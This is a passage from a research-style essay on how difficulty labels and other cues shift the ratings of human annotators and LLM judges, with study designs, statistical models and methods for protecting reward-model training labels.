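raters per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

Here d is the standardised effect. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires 392 raters per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 requires 1,568.

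If each rater gives m ratings, and two ratings by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the number becomes

raters per group = (15.68 / d²) × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) / m

The table assumes ρ = 0.2.

| Ratings per rater | Raters per group for d = 0.2 | Raters per group for d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 392 | 1,568 |
| 5 | 142 | 565 |
| 10 | 110 | 440 |
| 20 | 95 | 377 |

Having each rater score ten answers instead of one helps a great deal, but going from ten to twenty adds little, because scoring more answers doesn't make a generous rater less generous.

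More raters also cannot make up for too few questions, because the hint may matter a lot for physics and not at all for cooking. If its true effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, an experiment with 50 questions needs about 2.7 times as many raters as the table gives for d = 0.1, and one with 200 questions needs about 1.2 times as many.

Some of the planned comparisons need still larger samples. Detecting a move from 50% to 55% in the vote takes about 1,560 independent votes per group, and detecting a move to 53% takes about 4,350. If each rater gives only one rating, detecting a change in the gap between correct and wrong answers takes four times as many raters as detecting an equally large change in leniency. Fewer raters are needed if each one scores both kinds of answer, because their personal generosity then cancels out of the gap.

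By the same formula, the driving experiment, with 46 people per group, had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.58 or larger. Unsurprisingly, neither video differed reliably from no video (p = 0.229 for the crash and 0.847 for the safe driving). Those comparisons are compatible with effects that would matter in a large project.

### Raters who guess the purpose

People who work out what an experiment is testing may try to give the researchers the result they want, which psychologists call a demand effect. A bare line reading "This question is hard" makes this more likely, and a rater who sees "hard" on one question and "easy" on the next will probably guess the purpose at once. This is the main reason to give each rater only one kind of hint, even though the experiment would need fewer raters if each saw both kinds.

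The label can also be less conspicuous. Every group, including the control group, could see a small box with the question's topic and an identification number, and for groups given the hint, the box could also list the difficulty. At the end, the researchers should ask raters what they thought the study was about. They should not just drop those who guessed correctly, because the hint affects who guesses correctly, and the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

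A better check is to tell one small group of raters that the researchers expect higher ratings for hard questions, and tell another that they expect lower ones. If ratings barely differ between the groups, a wish to please the researchers cannot explain much of the main result, but it might if the ratings differ widely.

Some of what looks like a demand effect would also occur in real annotation work. A contractor who sees a difficulty tag may reasonably conclude that the company wants them to take difficulty into account, even though nobody is testing a hypothesis on them. The experiment should therefore try to keep raters from guessing what the researchers hope to find, but not from assuming that a label on the form is relevant to the task.

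### Analysing the ratings

The distance between a 2 and a 3 may not feel the same to a rater as the distance between a 4 and a 5. An ordinal model avoids assuming that it does. It treats each rating as a position on a continuous scale of opinion, which thresholds divide into the five marks. A mixed model also estimates how generous each rater is and how good each response is. For a rating above some mark k,

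log(P(above k) / P(k or below)) = h + u + v − θ(k)

Here h is the effect of the hint, u is the rater's generosity, v is the quality of the response and θ(k) is the threshold between mark k and the next. The researchers would add a term that lets the hint affect correct and wrong answers differently, and would let the hint's effect vary between questions. The same model works for votes if a tie counts as the middle of three categories.

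The basic version assumes that the hint shifts the odds equally at every threshold. Raters who make allowances may break this assumption, for instance if they turn 2s into 3s out of sympathy but never turn 4s into 5s. Dandekar and colleagues compared each person's average rating instead of using an ordinal mixed model, both for this reason and because 46 people per group were too few to estimate such a model reliably. With several hundred raters per group, researchers can let the hint have a different effect at each threshold and check whether the simpler model was good enough.

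This model cannot separate a change of opinion from scale distortion, however much data there is, because adding 0.2 to h gives exactly the same predictions as lowering every threshold by 0.2. Only the choices between answers to different questions can show which happened.

### One reward model per hint

The last step is to train reward models on the ratings. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) did something similar in *Annotation Sensitivity*, using labels for offensive language and hate speech. They randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts of the same task, such as one screen with both questions or two screens with one each. In each layout, three people labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets. The share labelled as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across the layouts.

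Kern and colleagues then trained separate language models on the labels from each layout, repeating the training ten times with different random starting points. For offensive language, agreement between models from different layouts ranged from 0.68 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two models trained on fresh labels from the same layout would also disagree somewhat, so these figures alone do not show how much the layout mattered. Models predicted test labels from their own layout no better than labels from the others, so a model that has learned biased labels will not necessarily predict similar labels unusually well.

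For difficulty hints, researchers would need one set of ratings under "hard", one under "easy" and two separate sets with no hint. Comparing the models trained on the two no-hint sets would show how much rankings differ by chance alone. With 3,000 questions, two responses to each and three ratings per response, the four sets would require 72,000 ratings, or 1,440 raters giving 50 each. Because this would be expensive, it should wait until the smaller experiment has found a shift.

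Every model would then score the same new responses without hints. The main result would be how often two models disagree about which of two responses is better. Accuracy is not sensitive enough for this, because swapping 10% of the labels in Wu's experiment barely affected accuracy but reversed the model's preference in 11% of pairs. Some of those reversals may have been ordinary variation between training runs, which this experiment would measure by comparing its two no-hint models. Wu also found that a statistical test on several models trained from different starting points could detect even this level of corruption. The test needs clean labels for comparison, which companies rarely have but this experiment would.

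The researchers know which responses are correct, so they can also have each reward model pick the best of several answers and count how often it picks a correct one. If the ranking changes but this count doesn't, the change may only reflect taste.

Real projects would probably use a hint on only some questions. The researchers already have ratings of every response under every hint, so they can imitate this without new raters. They could train one more model on the "hard" ratings of the physics questions and the no-hint ratings of everything else. They would then compare it with the no-hint models to see whether it ranks physics answers higher relative to answers to other questions, and whether adding technical terms to a cooking answer raises its score more.

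## When raters should be told about difficulty, and how labels can be protected

A difficulty hint can make ratings either more accurate or less accurate. Suppose a project wants its labels to record only how good each answer is, and Answer B, with its upside-down fraction, deserves a 3. If "most experts fail this" leads a rater to excuse the error and give a 4, the label becomes less accurate. But another rater might have missed the error without the hint and given a 5. If the hint prompts that rater to redo the calculation and give a 3 instead, the label becomes more accurate.

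A project may also want to measure the model's ability rather than the quality of the answer. Raters can then legitimately give extra credit for a hard question, but the form should specify how much, because they cannot work that out from the word "hard".

### Telling bias from information

Research on AI judges, which are language models that rate answers in place of people, often counts any change of this kind as bias. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives a formal version. Let s(x) be the judge's score for an input x, and let T be a change that preserves the facts and logic of the answer. An unbiased judge satisfies

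E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where E is the average over repeated judgements. Adding a difficulty hint leaves the answer untouched, so this rule treats the useful correction from 5 to 3 as bias too. The rule works for cues that cannot help anyone judge, such as a random number. For a true hint, researchers also need answers whose correctness they have verified, to see whether the hint improves raters' decisions or only moves their scores.

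The table gives an invented example in which raters accept or reject 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones.

| Condition | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 80 | 40 | 140 |
| Hint that only makes raters stricter | 70 | 30 | 140 |
| Hint that leads to useful checking | 80 | 25 | 155 |

Overall accuracy can mislead when most of the answers are wrong, as they may be on hard questions. With 20 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, the raters who only became stricter would make 70 right decisions out of 100 with the hint, compared with 64 without it. But they would be no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, because the gap between the two acceptance rates would still be 40 points. Researchers should therefore report the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers separately.

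Experiments on AI judges show that scores and accuracy do not always change together. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 judge designs, whose accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. Yet the leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), an instruction to give the highest rating raised one judge's relevance scores by 2.7 percentage points and brought them closer to the reference ratings. That instruction contains no information about the text, so the scores probably moved closer because the judge had been too strict before.

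A large change in scores can also be partly a correction. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that adding a reference answer marked 5 out of 5 changed between 35% and 49% of the scores given by five AI judges. The baseline prompt had no reference answer, so the judges gained both a number and an example of good work.

Closer checking can also cause errors, because raters who redo a hard calculation may get it wrong. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that AI models rejected more correct answers when checking harder problems, while their ability to catch wrong answers did not change consistently. On hard problems, 39.1% of these mistaken rejections included an error in the checker's own solution. The study varied actual difficulty, not a difficulty label, but a person who recalculates the balloon's angle and inverts the fraction would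 likewise reject Answer A.

Raters should see a difficulty hint only if a test on verified answers shows that it makes their ratings more accurate. A hint they can check is likely to help more than a general warning. If the hint is "a common mistake is to invert the fraction", raters know what to look for, whereas "most experts fail this" warns them that the question is hard but also suggests that the answer is bad. Dandekar and colleagues advise telling raters what an agent can do, but this information matters mainly when the agent has further steps to take.

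### Hiding hints and equalising the display

The simplest way to protect labels is to not show raters the hint. Developers who need difficulty tags to choose prompts can keep them in a separate file. They can also hide model names, reasoning times and thinking panels, and make both answers appear at the same speed. The best evidence that these details affect ratings is the compar:IA lottery, in which answers that appeared all at once lost votes.

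Even if the difficulty tag is hidden, a rater can see that the balloon question is tricky, and Answer B will still look like more work than Answer A because it is longer. Showing the same cue with both answers does not fully protect pointwise ratings either, because the cue can lower both scores.

Developers can use what they know about difficulty without telling the raters. They can send physics questions to people who know physics, allow more time for hard questions and collect more ratings of them. This provides some of the benefit of an accurate hint with less risk that raters will make allowances. A rater who gets twice the usual time may still guess that the question is hard.

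### Comparing answers to the same question

Pairwise choices protect against a hint that raises the ratings of both answers equally, because the increase cancels out when the answers are compared. They may also be better at detecting quality. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks. A language model had written answers to each task at three intended levels of quality, following instructions to be more or less thorough, precise and nuanced. The lawyers scored the answers to some tasks with a detailed rubric and made pairwise choices on the others.

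| Measure | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of comparisons favouring the better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The difference looks larger in the first row than in the second because Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgements on a task before calculating the first row's correlation. With pooling, a modest but consistent preference for the better answers is enough to put the three levels in the right order.

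The better answers were also usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the weaker answer to be either shorter or longer than the better one. From the change in votes, they estimated that about 66% of the above-chance preference for better answers was associated with length. If that share held for every pair, only about 6 of the 17 points above an even vote would not be associated with length. Some of this association is probably legitimate, because a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions.

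The lawyers saw no difficulty hints, so the experiment didn't test whether hints affect pairwise choices. But it showed how much length can matter when raters compare two answers directly, so a hint shown above both might still lead them to favour the longer one.

Developers who have pointwise ratings can get similar protection by subtracting each prompt's average rating. If a hint raises the balloon answers from 4 and 3 to 4.5 and 3.5, the results are +0.5 and −0.5 with or without the hint. But if an effort label raises only Answer B, from 3 to 3.5, the results are +0.25 and −0.25. Subtracting the average doesn't correct this error, so the gap between the answers remains half what it should be.

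Subtracting prompt averages also removes real differences between prompts. A question that both models answered badly ends up with the same average as one that both answered well. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found this weakness in the reward model they trained only on differences within prompts. Developers should therefore subtract prompt averages to rank answers to the same question, but not to filter a whole dataset.

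### Concrete rubrics

A specific rubric can leave raters less room for sympathy. The criterion "states an angle between 11 and 13 degrees" gives a rater almost no way to reward Answer B for attempting a hard problem, while "shows good understanding" makes that easy. Detailed criteria may be one reason the Greek examiners made no visible allowance for mediation tasks.

A list of criteria can exclude irrelevant impressions and still miss much of what makes one answer better, as the weak rubric scores in JudgmentBench show. When Yang and colleagues compared answers of different quality on one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. The rubrics, which legal experts had written before this experiment, may not have covered the qualities that the researchers varied.

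Specific criteria protect only raters who can apply them. Votes on compar:IA suggest that cues can influence raters even when correctness has its own box. A rater who cannot calculate the balloon's angle needs the acceptable range on the form. A sensible compromise is to use a rubric for facts that raters can check and a pairwise choice for the rest, and to state on the form whether difficulty should count.

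### Showing the hint at random

A project that wants to keep a true hint can show it to a random half of the raters and record who saw it. This involves no deception, because nobody sees a false statement. If both groups rate the same answers, the hint's average effect is

b = average rating with the hint − average rating without it

With 1,000 independent ratings in each group and a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.045 points. A shift of 0.2 would be obvious, and one of 0.05 would not. Developers can subtract the estimate from the hinted ratings, or let the training process estimate it from the votes:

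P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) − b × h)))

Here h is 1 if the label is beside Answer B, −1 if it is beside Answer A, and 0 if neither answer has one. After training, developers drop the hint term and use only the scores r.

Recording which answers carry a label is as important as assigning labels at random. "This model reasoned for four minutes" can truthfully appear only beside answers that took four minutes, and those may be longer than average. If they are, labelled answers will be longer than unlabelled ones across the whole dataset, even when only a random half of the four-minute answers carry the label. The record lets developers compare ratings of the same four-minute answers with and without the label. Otherwise, the reward model could still learn to reward length for an effect the label caused.

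Subtracting the hint's average effect from every rating is not enough if the hint affects correct and wrong answers differently. Suppose half the answers are wrong, and the hint raises their ratings by 0.4 points because raters excuse the errors, but doesn't change the ratings of correct answers. Subtracting the average effect of 0.2 leaves the wrong answers 0.2 too high and makes the correct ones 0.2 too low, so the gap between them is still off by 0.4 points. Developers would need to estimate the effect separately for correct and wrong answers, which again requires some questions with verified answers.

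Unlike the other protections, this one also shows whether the hint was worth including. A project could start by showing the hint to a random half of the raters, then remove it or show it to everyone, depending on how the two groups did on the verified questions.

### A practice batch before labelling

Raters get a sense of what the scale means from their first few items, so a project can choose those items carefully. Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, tested this on people who rated how positive customer reviews were, from 1 to 5. The researchers treated the average rating from a large group as the true value. Very positive opening reviews led to lower ratings afterwards, and very negative ones led to higher ratings, a pattern known as a contrast effect.

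Toker and colleagues trained a model to predict which opening reviews would lead to small errors, then used it to derive rules for choosing them. The first review should not be extreme, the second should be very negative, and the third should be rated close to 3, with broad agreement about the second and third. Raters scored three such reviews before the fifteen that counted.

The researchers measured how far the average error exceeded the minimum that whole-number ratings make unavoidable. This excess was 0.58 points with no practice reviews, 0.54 with three random ones and 0.47 with the chosen three. The improvement was greatest on the first five reviews, where the error fell from 0.61 to 0.46. The same rules, derived from food reviews, reduced the error on hotel reviews from 0.21 to 0.16. The researchers added participants as needed to reach statistical significance, which makes false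 positives more likely, so the exact gains are somewhat uncertain.

A practice batch addresses anchoring on earlier items, but a difficulty hint appears with every new question, even after the batch ends. Measuring error against the group average is another problem, because a hint that shifted everyone's ratings by half a point would shift the average too and leave the measured error unchanged. A batch aimed at difficulty hints would need easy and hard questions with verified answers, and probably feedback when a rater excuses a mistake. Toker and colleagues did not test this kind of training in how to use hints.

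### Giving suspicious labels less weight

Developers who already have a dataset may not know what the raters saw. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose reducing the influence of votes that look biased. They multiply the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number β, which, like the sensitivity in Xing's formula, describes how closely a vote follows the true difference. Most training uses the same β for every vote. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model to estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and then set

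β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ sets how suspicious a vote must be before it loses influence, and k sets how sharply its influence drops. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a vote with D = 0.1 has a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 has a β of 0.02. A vote with a β close to zero has almost no effect on the reward model's training.

The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger known reasoning errors, such as judging a detailed story more probable than a simpler one that includes it. They simulated the raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, a language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training and 67.6% after training with the adjusted weights. After training with the usual fixed β, it learned the bias and was correct less than 2% of the time.

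The method's success depended on the detector's accuracy. The method improved results by over 80 points compared with ordinary training for the 21 types of bias that the detector identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types where accuracy was below 55%.

A difficulty hint would probably belong with those four. The detector receives the question, the answers and the choice, but not the rater's screen, where the hint appears. A rater might choose Answer B because of the hint, a preference for explanations or ignorance of the physics, and the vote looks the same in each case. A detector that could solve the physics problem could flag the choice because B's angle is wrong, but it could then have labelled the pair itself. If both answers are acceptable, there may be nothing to flag.

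Developers could give the detector a record of the hint, but they should not then distrust every vote cast after a hint, because some raters will have judged well despite the hint or because of it. Horter and colleagues make a similar point, which is why their detector assesses the chosen answer as well as the situation.

### Replacing people with AI judges

Developers control everything an AI judge reads, but anything they leave in its prompt can affect the score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight language models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt contained no information about earlier ratings. In another, it described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew that score at random from below 4, the mark needed for acceptance, and the judges had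 no way of knowing this.

The added information lowered average ratings for all eight models, from 0.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The drop was statistically significant for seven of them.

A third condition, which said that the text was a revision but gave no score, is closer to a difficulty hint. In a follow-up on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 with the revision wording alone, and 4.36 with the revision wording, previous score and attempt number. The revision wording alone produced almost a third of the drop. The rest may not be due to the score alone, because the full version also added the attempt number. Changing the previous score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference to how likely the model was to choose each mark, whereas a simple pull towards the previous score would have changed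 those probabilities.

The wording had no such effect in a test on business messages, where GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 cases that another model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% with no added information and 23.0% when told that this was a revision, but only 11.3% when it also saw the earlier wrong label.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried two remedies with GPT-4.1, asking it to reason step by step or warning it to ignore the added information. The table shows the results for one summary and for 219 business messages where the previous label was deliberately wrong.

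| Extra instruction | Summary score, nothing added | Summary score, previous score added | Change in score | Change in accuracy on messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | −7.8 points |
| Reason step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | −5.5 points |
| Ignore the added information | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | 0.0 points |

Neither instruction reduced the total effect on the summary. The warning raised the score GPT-4.1 gave after seeing a previous score, but it raised the score given without one by about as much. On the messages, however, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy. One summary and one set of messages are limited evidence for either rejecting warnings or relying on them. Deleting the irrelevant information is safer than asking a judge to ignore it.

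Newer models are also sensitive to labels. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. The text stayed the same, but the filename named either no author, a person called Sergey or Chen, or one of three AI models. Average ratings typically shifted by 0.1 to 0.2 points, but for one judge and one document, the highest-rated and lowest-rated labels differed by 0.85.

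The averages hid shifts in opposite directions. Gemini rated the "Chen" version of an exam answer 0.24 points above the "Sergey" version, but rated the "Chen" version of a book extract 0.35 points lower. Across all four documents, the difference was only 0.05 points on average, so subtracting the average label effect would have corrected almost none of these shifts. The same correction could fail for difficulty hints.

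Examples in the prompt can also change an AI judge's standards. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used a small language model to decide whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. When three of the four worked examples in its prompt were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of answers in one dataset and 83% in another, compared with 56.5% and 63.5% by human consensus. When three of the four were rejections, it stayed within two points of the human rate. Each skew was tested with only one set of examples, and the mostly accepting set also had a different mix of questions, so the asymmetry needs more testing. Still, a developer who uses several generously marked hard questions as examples of fair marking could make the judge more generous on all questions.

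Cues about other people's opinions seem to affect ratings more than cues about where the work came from. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which concerns edited images, a statement of majority opinion raised scores for following instructions by 0.24 to 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, while naming a model changed them by −0.10 to +0.13. The majority opinion resembles a quality anchor because it is a judgment of how good the result is, whereas the model's name is more like a difficulty hint. But source labels can matter more in other tasks. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that AI judges favoured answers labelled as recent or written by an expert, and rarely mentioned the label in their explanations. A developer therefore cannot rule out an effect by reading a judge's explanations.

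Seven searches in December 2026 found no test of how difficulty labels affect AI judges. The nearest evidence on effort is in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), where mentioning the effort behind a wrong maths answer often raised its score slightly. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) made programs look more complex by adding a function that never ran. This made GPT-4o stricter, and it recognised 77.7% of correct Python programs instead of 84.7%. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient, recognising slightly more of the correct programs but catching only 56.8% of the wrong ones instead of 63.5%.

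A developer could run the missing test by having an AI judge rate the same verified answers with and without "This question is hard". Memory of the first rating would not affect the second, as it could with a person. The test would be cheap, since Popov's first experiment collected 10,944 ratings for about $36. The result might not apply to another judge, since *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found that two designs differing only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of ambiguous items. It would be even weaker evidence about people, who can respond to the same change in the opposite direction.
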